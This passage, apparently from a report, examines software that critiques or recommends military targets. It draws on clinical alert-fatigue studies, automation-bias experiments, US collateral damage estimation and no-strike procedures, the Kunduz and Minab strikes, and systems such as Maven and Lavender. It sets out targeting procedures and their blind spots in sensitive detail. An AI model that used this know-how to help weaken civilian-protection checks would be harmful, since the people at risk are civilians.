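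Doctors most often explained an override by saying they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Both can be good reasons. But five of the 23 studies looked for harm after inappropriate overrides, and all five found an increase in adverse drug effects.

Alerts can be useful even when clinicians override them often. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and 58 of them reported better prescribing with alerts, although studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published. In one of the reviewed studies, wound infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

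### Fatigue or sound judgement

The usual explanation for these override rates is alert fatigue. Doctors see so many unhelpful alerts that they pay less attention to all of them and dismiss important ones along with trivial ones. The rival explanation is that most alerts are irrelevant and doctors are right to override them. In that case, the alerts waste time, but the high override rate is not itself dangerous.

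The key figure is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real fault. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli et al., 2018) found values from 8% to 83% for drug-order alerts, with most between 20% and 40%. Values were highest when the software took account of test results and the patient's other illnesses. If 30% of alerts are right, a doctor with perfect judgement would override the other 70%.

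The predictive value depends on what counts as a real fault. In 2026, *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* reported on software that checks prescriptions for hospital pharmacists. Of the 310 alerts it produced at one hospital, 309 were technically correct and 243 were relevant to the patient, but only 82 were useful. The predictive value was therefore nearly 100% if alerts only had to be correct, but about 26% if they had to be useful. An alert that the latest report on a target is 40 days old could be equally correct for a bridge and a mobile command post, but useful only for the command post.

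Evidence from heavy overriders supports both explanations. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary-care practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40%, a high share for this field. The researchers then checked eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of the 496 appropriate, but the other 158 had put patients at risk of conditions such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

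Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether the volume and repetition of alerts affect how often clinicians accept them. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians around New York, including about 1.3 million reminders, such as a notice that a vaccine was due. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. For each five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year, acceptance fell by 10%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

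If that relationship is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, which is close to the typical figures in the study. That is 0.60 accepted reminders per visit. With four reminders, the clinician would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five, about 10%, or 0.49.

The number of reminders may not cause the drop in acceptance, because clinicians who receive more reminders also tend to have sicker patients, for whom a standard reminder may be less suitable. Repeated reminders are also more likely to be irrelevant, so the drop could reflect sound judgement as well as fatigue. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left little room to detect a further fall. Once they had overridden a drug alert, they overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time.

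Ancker and colleagues also looked for a gradual loss of attention to newly introduced reminders and found no clear pattern. Attention fell after an early peak for only one of the six reminders, which concerned flu vaccination and was therefore seasonal. However, they cite an experiment in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

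People can also decide that a critic is not worth their attention without getting tired of it, and they would miss a real fault either way. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff didn't rely on the alerts in their records system, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

### What the false-alarm rate does to 1,000 nominations

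Consider again the invented campaign of 1,000 nominations, 40 of them flawed. Suppose a critic catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the sound nominations. It produces 32 correct alerts and 96 false ones. In general,

positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of nominations that are flawed, s is the share of flaws the critic catches, and f is the share of sound nominations it wrongly flags. The table compares this critic with two others, also invented.

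| | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | Catches 60%, wrongly flags 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| False alerts | 96 | 19 | 19 |
| All alerts | 128 | 51 | 43 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 63% | 56% |
| Flaws with no alert | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The critic's 128 alerts would identify 32 of the 40 flaws. If staff overrode 90% of those alerts without regard to merit, they would correct about three flaws and let about 37 pass.

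The 90% override rate means little without the alerts' predictive value. Staff who judged every alert perfectly would still override the 96 false ones, 75% of the total. A 90% rate would mean overriding 115 alerts, so at least 19 of those must be correct.

A critic that catches fewer flaws can therefore lead staff to correct more of them. If staff acted on 60% of alerts from the critic in the last column, they would correct about 14 flaws, compared with three for the noisier one. This assumes staff pay more attention to better alerts, which is plausible, but the 60% is invented and nobody has published such a rate for targeting staff.

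A critic's predictive value falls as the nominations improve. If ten of the 1,000 nominations were flawed, the critic in the first column would produce eight correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its alerts would be correct. False alarms also accumulate across checks. A critic with ten independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of sound nominations would wrongly flag nearly 10% of them. A specification should therefore limit false alarms for the whole critic, not for each rule.

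### Severity tiers and filters

With severity tiers, the software interrupts only for the most serious alerts and puts the rest in a list or a margin note, much as AI Consult separates red alerts from yellow ones. Suppose the critic with 128 alerts puts 24 in its top tier, 16 of them correct, and staff examine all 24 but act on only 10% of the others. They would correct about 18 flaws instead of three. Designers have to decide whether "serious" refers to how much harm a fault would do if it were real or how likely it is to be real. A slight chance that a building is a clinic may deserve an interruption more than a definite spelling mistake in its name.

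Filtering removes alerts altogether. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital turned off irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Removing repeated alerts for the same patient would be an easy next step. A critic for target nominations could also show each alert once and repeat it only if the evidence changes.

Software developers now use machine learning to decide which alerts to show. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. Its alerts were five times more relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The eightfold figure probably refers to the share of alerts that led to a change. If so, the total number of changes fell by more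 than 90%, and some of the lost changes may have been worthwhile.

Filtering has also reduced alerts from patient monitors. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) reports that staff who followed 445 patients with implanted heart monitors reviewed 4,261 alerts before the hospitals switched on an AI filter and 2,509 afterwards, a fall of 41%. But the filter suppressed only 1,007 alerts, so the remaining drop of 745 must have had another cause. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026), fixed clinical thresholds and minimum durations cut alerts from a median of 74 to five per patient per day. The researchers caution that their study cannot show whether the filter kept the signals of real deterioration.

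Counting suppressed alerts is easy, but finding out what a filter has hidden requires someone to investigate cases that raised no alert. A filter may also work less well at a new site. The software that checks prescriptions for pharmacists produced useful alerts 86% of the time at the hospital where researchers first validated it, but only 26% at the hospital with 310 alerts.

Machine-learning filters often learn from users' past responses, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that this can perpetuate poor decisions. If analysts habitually dismiss alerts that two reports share one informant, because tracing the reports is tedious, a filter trained on their dismissals would learn to hide those alerts, including the correct ones. Training it on later findings about the targets would avoid this, but these findings are scarce.

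### Required reasons and hard stops

A critic can require a reason before it accepts an override. This slows careless dismissals and leaves a record for anyone reviewing the decision. But the requirement doesn't guarantee any thought, since the reasons that Poly and colleagues collected include "other" with no explanation. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites only single-site studies showing that severity tiers, required reasons and machine-learning filters are feasible.

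A hard stop is an alert that blocks an action until a set condition is met. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial that they and their colleagues published in 2010 about orders for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the two drugs in the invented clinic visit at the start. Pharmacists at two Philadelphia hospitals already telephoned clinicians who ordered both. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all junior doctors, to continue with these calls or to receive a hard stop.

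The hard stop blocked the order. A clinician could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group. In the other group, the same rule would have produced 148 alerts, and clinicians responded desirably in 13.5% of those cases.

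Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the hard stop were 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. With the hard stop, 43% of alerts were followed by a new order, compared with 86.5% without it. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

The hospitals' ethics board at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to half the clinicians, but after about six months it stopped the trial. One patient in the hard-stop group had received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient had not received it as a preventive treatment. Two others had gone without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by these delays.

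Four patients is a large number relative to the 52 whose orders triggered the hard stop. The trial did not measure how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it cannot show whether patients were better or worse off overall. It does show that a hard stop can make a false alarm more harmful. An ordinary alert that is wrong wastes a few seconds, but a wrong hard stop can delay a necessary treatment until someone reaches the pharmacist.

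If the critic with 128 alerts used a hard stop for every alert, it would block 96 sound nominations. In deliberate targeting the staff might lose only a day on each, but in dynamic targeting they might lose the target or leave a unit under fire waiting for support. Hard stops therefore suit checks that are rarely wrong and protect against grave harm, such as a check for coordinates that fall on a hospital on the no-strike list. The specification should also name a person who can lift the block and state how quickly that person must answer.

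### When no alert appears

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured how people perform with an aid that sometimes fails to alert them. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the research, eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response.

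The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that it could do both and that the gauges were always accurate. Even so, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

In the 1999 paper, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The abstract states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not overall. If the aid had failed at about one event in five instead of 12 in 100, and behaviour had stayed the same, the two groups would have performed equally.

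Excessive trust does not fully explain the omissions. The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still left the gauge monitoring to it, probably because following the target took most of their attention. Alberdi (2009) objects to the label "over-reliance" for much the same reason that Layton and colleagues did in flight planning. Organisations that accept the label tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

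Other experiments by the same group support that doubt. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained people about automation bias, commission errors fell but omission errors did not, and two-person crews missed as many events as people working alone. A second signature on a nomination may therefore add little if both officers are relying on the same software. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in airline-type cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

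The same problem occurs among specialists in breast screening. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. In the screening research Alberdi draws on, readers using the software missed more of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers without it did. The researchers had included an unusually large number of such cancers, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic. Readers can make this error without trusting the software blindly. Someone unsure about a faint shadow may decide it is harmless because the software didn't mark it.

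A critic's silence is evidence that a nomination is sound. The critic with 128 alerts stays silent on 872 nominations. Eight of those (0.9%) are flawed, compared with 4% of all nominations, so it is reasonable for an officer to check the 872 less closely. But the critic's rules do not cover the flaws in those eight, so only a person's own checking can find them.

Penda's green tick showed officers that a check had finished, but not what it had covered. A critic could instead list what it examined and what it could not. For one nomination, the list might show that the critic compared the coordinates with the no-strike list, could not trace the source of one report, and has no test of what the building is used for. None of these experiments tested such a display, and staff might learn to skip the list as readily as they skip alerts.

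## Starting from the checks that targeting already has

US targeting staff already use two procedures that work much like a critic. Collateral damage estimation (CDE) and the check against the no-strike list both start from a target that somebody else has proposed and can produce an objection to it. People carry them out with some help from software, so neither is a critiquing aid in the strict sense. But a new critic would work beside them, so its designers need to know which errors these procedures can catch.

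The most detailed public description of these checks is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that applies to all US commands. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course outline (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, and Defense Daily describes one of the editions in between as classified, so some details have probably changed.

### Collateral damage estimation, level by level

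An analyst marks out a hazard area around the target, based on how far a weapon's effects could reach, and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next of five levels, which uses more specific information about the weapon and the surroundings.

| Level | What the analyst asks | What a "low" result supports |
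|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Is any civilian object near enough for conventional weapons in general to harm it? | A strike with few restrictions |
| 2. General analysis | Is it near enough for guided weapons in general to harm it? | A strike with guided weapons |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Is it within reach of the particular weapon and fuse that staff have in mind? | A strike with that weapon and fuse |
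| 4. Refined analysis | If the warhead explodes underground or inside the target, will the blast damage buildings nearby? | A strike with the fuse set that way |
| 5. Casualty analysis | How many civilians is the strike likely to kill or injure? | A strike if the number is within the limit for the operation |

Levels 2 to 4 also have versions for unguided bombs and for artillery. People can still get hurt when the result is "low". For the first three levels, the Joint Chiefs set the radius so that a person standing unprotected in the open beyond it has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the limit is damage to less than 1% of a neighbouring building's structure, assuming civilians are indoors.

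In an invented example, staff nominate a fuel depot 150 metres from a clinic. The hazard radius is 500 metres at level 1, 300 at level 2 and 200 for the chosen bomb at level 3, so the estimate is "high" each time. At level 4 the analyst assumes a fuse setting that makes the bomb explode inside the depot, and the radius shrinks to 40 metres. The estimate is now "low", provided the crew uses that bomb with that fuse setting. If the clinic were 25 metres away, the analyst would go on to level 5 and estimate casualties from population tables.

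Level 5 can move the decision to a higher authority. The rules of engagement for an operation could set a cutoff for expected civilian casualties. If the estimate exceeded it, the case became "5-High" and went to a review process for sensitive targets, which can reach the defense secretary or the president. Commanders also send cases there because of possible political consequences, environmental damage or effects across a border.

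Joint doctrine dropped the cutoff value in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a number, commanders lose a "forcing mechanism" for discussing civilian deaths. The Defense Department maintains that its estimation process is rigorous.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge the method's limits. It assumes that the weapon works and lands where the crew aimed it. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. It also leaves out secondary explosions, so a strike on a real weapons cache in a residential street could do far more harm than estimated. The 2015 instruction does not require an estimate for tank guns, or for guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres that aircraft fire directly at a target.

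The method also does little to test whether the target is what the nomination claims. The first of its five basic questions concerns positive identification, or whether staff have established what the object is. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs reworded that question to reflect that identification is not primarily the CDE analyst's responsibility.

### How a site gets onto the no-strike list

Each regional US command keeps a no-strike list for its own area, usually through one coordinator. The commander approves the list. Anyone with relevant information can propose a site, including the armed services, the State Department, allies and aid organisations. The proposal needs a location, a function and, if possible, an outline of the building. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the analysts who check each proposal and confirm the site's function code, a number that classifies what a facility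 does. If a site is at risk, a command can add it before anyone has verified it.

The sites fall into two categories. The more sensitive one includes hospitals, schools, embassies, religious buildings, refugee camps and dams, and the other includes housing, markets, sports grounds and most public utilities. The list and the target records were both held in the Modernized Integrated Database. Staff can produce a first version of the list by searching that database for certain function codes, so the search will miss a school coded as a barracks.

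A protected site can also be on a military base. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to give such a site its own record and to assume it is protected unless someone confirms otherwise.

Whenever the no-strike list or a target list changes, the command has to compare them, and staff must check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. If a target matches, the command cannot strike it until the regional commander or a designated representative takes it off the no-strike list and records why. The exceptions are when intelligence confirms military use and the strike cannot wait, or when troops are taking fire from the site. If the listed site is only close to the target, the strike can go ahead, but the analyst has to count the site in the collateral damage estimate.

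### Both checks in the terms of critic design

| | Collateral damage estimation | No-strike list |
|---|---|---|
| How it finds fault | Tests the planned strike against set limits | Tests the target against a register |
| Force of the objection | Advisory, but a high casualty estimate passes the decision upward | Hard stop that a named commander can lift |
| Offers an alternative | Yes, such as another weapon, fuse or aim point | No |
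| Main assumption | The target has the function in its record | The register contains every protected site, in the right place |

The estimate and the no-strike list are both rule-testing critics. The estimate is advisory, because the Joint Chiefs state that it should not be the only reason to hold up fire on a legal military target. The no-strike list suits a hard stop, but the stop works only if someone checks the target against the list.

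A third, smaller check, for completeness, can find missing information in a target folder but can't detect false entries. Popular Science quotes the Pentagon's 2016 manual on target development, which calls for each folder to contain at least minimal information on collateral damage before vetting.

### The error that neither check looks for

Suppose the fuel depot in the invented example is really a school, and the nearest other building is 150 metres away. The analyst gets the same radii and the same "low" result, because the method measures harm outward from the target. At level 5, analysts do count civilians inside a target, but only if they have classed it as serving both military and civilian purposes. If they have classed the school as purely military, the estimate includes no civilians inside it.

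The no-strike list will not catch this error either if the school's only record has a military function code. So one wrong database entry can make both checks fail, even though they look independent. That entry matters so much because the 2016 manual, which Aftergood quotes, defines a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary".

### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical aid organisation, in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. MSF counted 42 dead. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to the US military again a few days earlier. General John Campbell, the commander of US forces in Afghanistan, presented the main findings of the US investigation that November, and US Central Command (CENTCOM) released a redacted report in April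 2016.

According to the investigation, the crew meant to hit an Afghan intelligence service building that Taliban fighters had reportedly seized. The crew had taken off early to help troops in danger, without a normal briefing or the no-strike list. Equipment on board then failed, which cut off video and electronic messages to headquarters. After a missile threat forced the aircraft away from its planned orbit, the target's coordinates led the crew's sensors to an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital.

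When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. About a minute before firing, they sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

The list could therefore have caught this error, but no one compared the coordinates with it. That check depended on a person remembering to make it within a minute, during what headquarters took to be an emergency. Software that checked each set of coordinates as it arrived could have found the match almost at once. It would still have needed someone to enter the coordinates, because the electronic link was down, and a way to stop the crew by radio. The exception for troops under fire did not apply, since the crew had seen no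 hostile activity at the hospital.

A second rule could have worked on the aircraft without any list, by warning the crew that the building in their sights was not at the coordinates they had received. CDE was less likely to help. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction, issued two months after the strike, exempts the kind of guns an AC-130 carries, and an estimate would have treated the hospital as the target anyway.

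CENTCOM attributed the strike to human error made worse by failures of process and equipment. It found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but did not find that they had committed a war crime, because they did not know the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced criminal charges. MSF objected to the military investigating itself and asked for an independent inquiry.

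### The school in Minab: findings on the record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is based on Bloomberg's reporting and puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Stars and Stripes (2026) cites Iranian officials' total of 175.

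The US government has published no findings about the strike and has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). In May, the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation would finish soon. In September, the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation.

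The published findings come from the UN fact-finding mission on Iran. In September it concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also found that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Its report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

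### The school in Minab: accounts from unnamed officials

Everything else about how the school became a target comes from anonymous sources. Within days, two US officials told Reuters that American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). People briefed on the preliminary findings later said that CENTCOM officers had set the coordinates from outdated DIA data (Spreading Justice, *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut*).

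Officials involved in the internal investigation told Bloomberg that the database still classed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there by 2019, but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The order to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours had also shortened the time for checking them.

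Satellite images also support the claim that the data were old. They show that a wall separated the school from the naval compound by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. No comparable public evidence supports the officials' account of what staff did with the data.

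### What part software played

Accounts of the software's role conflict. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list. They said the compound was probably on a list that the US had built over decades, and that the AI in use mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that software might have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have turned up the school.

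By September, officials involved in the investigation were citing overreliance on AI as one of the causes. They said that some CENTCOM staff had expected the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes, to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why. They also said that staff had entered the site into Maven with other candidates and that it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

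These accounts can be reconciled. The wrong classification was older than the software, so AI probably did not create the error. Staff may still have checked the site less carefully because they believed the software had already checked it. That would be an unusual omission error, because people would have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance when no system existed to give one. Only the unreleased report or staff testimony could confirm this.

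According to one unnamed person, Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many errors the functions miss or how often they raise false alarms.

### Which check could have caught the school

A school belongs in the most sensitive no-strike category, and under the 2015 instruction a school on a base should have had its own record and been presumed protected. If the officials' account is right, nobody had made that record in the targeting database, so even a careful comparison of the lists would have found no match. At Kunduz the entry existed and nobody compared it with the target, so faster matching would have helped there but not at Minab.

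CDE might have caught the error by chance. The Joint Chiefs ask for images no more than 90 days old before a strike, or 180 days with a waiver if there is no sign of change. An analyst looking for civilian objects in a recent image could have noticed a playground. But this requirement applies only to images used for the estimate, and the instruction explicitly sets no standard for refreshing the database. No public account shows which images the analysts used or how old they were.

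Reviewers normally recheck a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. The software is therefore a passive critic, which reviewers use only if they already suspect a problem. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for a comparison at Minab. Without one, a reviewer looking at a single recent image might see nothing wrong.

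Three further checks would have had a better chance of flagging the site. One would run the image comparison on every target without waiting for a request. Another would search for notes about the site in other intelligence systems, which held the analyst's remarks from 2019. A third would look up the location in public sources, such as the Iranian business listings where Reuters found the school. A rule based only on the age of the record would also have flagged the site, but it might have flagged a large share of the other targets too, because the list was compiled over decades.

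The officials also said that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike, although such reviews had become routine in recent years. The reviews were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether a specialist would have raised doubts about the school.

### The civilian-harm staff since 2025

The Pentagon expanded its civilian-harm staff after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Under a 2022 action plan, these specialists mapped where civilians were before an attack and investigated reports of harm afterwards. According to ProPublica, about 200 people did this work, including roughly 30 at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a coordinating centre near the Pentagon.

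Hegseth has since dismantled most of the programme against the advice of senior officers (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program*). People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts removed about 90% of the staff across several teams and left fewer than 20 people. Lawmakers wrote in a letter to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the cuts also removed civilian-harm specialists from target development teams and closed the civilian-harm office at Joint Special Operations Command.

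CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one. Cooper told a Senate committee that the other nine still work on reducing civilian casualties from other posts, and that dozens or even hundreds of people at the command are involved in that work. Talking Points Memo reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the lost posts for the Iran campaign. Neither statement shows whether anyone now reviews individual nominations as the specialists did.

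The cuts also affect what the military learns from civilian-casualty investigations, which are the main record of errors that every reviewer missed. In May Cooper told Congress that there was one active investigation from the 13,629 munitions used in the war. By August, officials had told The Intercept (2026) that there were hundreds of possible cases from Iran, and that CENTCOM's one remaining specialist had not yet finished those from Yemen.

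Lawmakers argue that the cuts may break federal law. The Pentagon's chief spokesman said in May that final decisions about the programme were pending and that the department would meet its legal requirements. In August, Rose and Allam reported that the criticism might lead to a partial restoration. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the next month the US sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians in combat, although it had co-founded the group that met.

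## Comparing software that recommends and software that critiques military plans

Much of the newer targeting software proposes objects, people or weapons for staff to accept, unlike the no-strike check and collateral damage estimation. Since the 1990s, researchers have built software that critiques military plans, but little of it seems to have gone beyond trials.

### What Maven Smart System proposes

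The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations, beginning with the analysis of drone video. Its main product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources on one map. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The report draws on unpublished Palantir documents, public demonstrations and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so part of the account comes from Palantir itself.

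Software can recommend targets, weapons and plans. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. When a user selects a target, another algorithm can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Language models can suggest courses of action, which are outline plans for achieving a mission.

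Accepting a proposal takes little effort. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrating how a detection enters the targeting process with "left click, right click, left click". A demonstration may skip steps that staff carry out in practice, such as compiling the target folder. The steps after approval can also run with little human involvement. According to *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Palantir representatives told Rozouvan that the software can connect the sensor to the weapon once a person approves a target.

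The map also outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue. This is a status display, and the user has to notice when a yellow box overlaps a blue outline. If the software alerted the user to the overlap, it would be a critic. Palantir reportedly added functions after the Minab school strike to flag inconsistent intelligence, and these would also make the software a critic.

The strongest argument for letting software propose first is that there is too much material for people to review. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded some video that nobody watched. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of its images. Software that critiques cannot help with images no analyst has looked at, because there is no human judgement to check.

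This argument applies to finding objects, but is weaker for deciding what they are used for. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends killed in the attack were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged its occupants.

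### What Central Command has confirmed about Iran

In March 2026 the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data in the Iran war. In remarks broadcast by the news programme Democracy Now!, he added that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. He did not name Maven, but Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that according to her own reporting the system is Maven, with image recognition and Anthropic's language model Claude.

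US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000. CSIS calls the first day's figure ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but Manson points out that the pace need not be due to AI. The number of available aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can strike, and much of the target list was older than the software.

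Central Command has been more specific about its earlier strikes in Iraq, in February 2024. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, describes this as the first such US statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student.

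Cooper's assurance concerns who makes the final decision. The pilots who chose the eastern route between two storms also made the final decision, but the computer's proposal still appears to have influenced some of them. To know how much independent judgement went into choosing a target, a commander would have to ask whether an analyst had assessed it before seeing the software's label.

### Gospel and Lavender

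The best-known Israeli systems differ in what they propose. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, the Gospel has reportedly selected and prioritised buildings and other structures in Gaza, while Lavender has listed people. Lavender's list at one point held 37,000 potential targets, mostly men it classed as possible junior members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Analysts received the output as intelligence reports and passed the targets they agreed with to a more senior officer for confirmation.

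Most public information about the two systems comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists. The Israeli military replied in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify people as terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts could describe the same software used in different ways. The database is a reference tool when an analyst looks up a man he already suspects, but it is a recommending aid, whatever its official name, when the analyst starts from a list of names that the software has marked as likely militants. Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University who studies targeting, told Democracy Now! that such systems do start the process by nominating targets to a bank. He called the technology "really persuasive" and doubted that people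 can review its output as fast as it arrives.

The length of the list also matters. If a hypothetical 5% of 37,000 entries were wrong, 1,850 people would be on the list by mistake, and reviewers would have to find them among 35,150 correct entries that look much the same.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia allows a rough comparison of periods with and without a recommending aid. Citing Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, the version of his investigation that Airwars published, that Maven reached a Somali airbase in December 2017, and he compares Airwars' records for the two years on either side. The first, second and fourth rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row is the second divided by the first.

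| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

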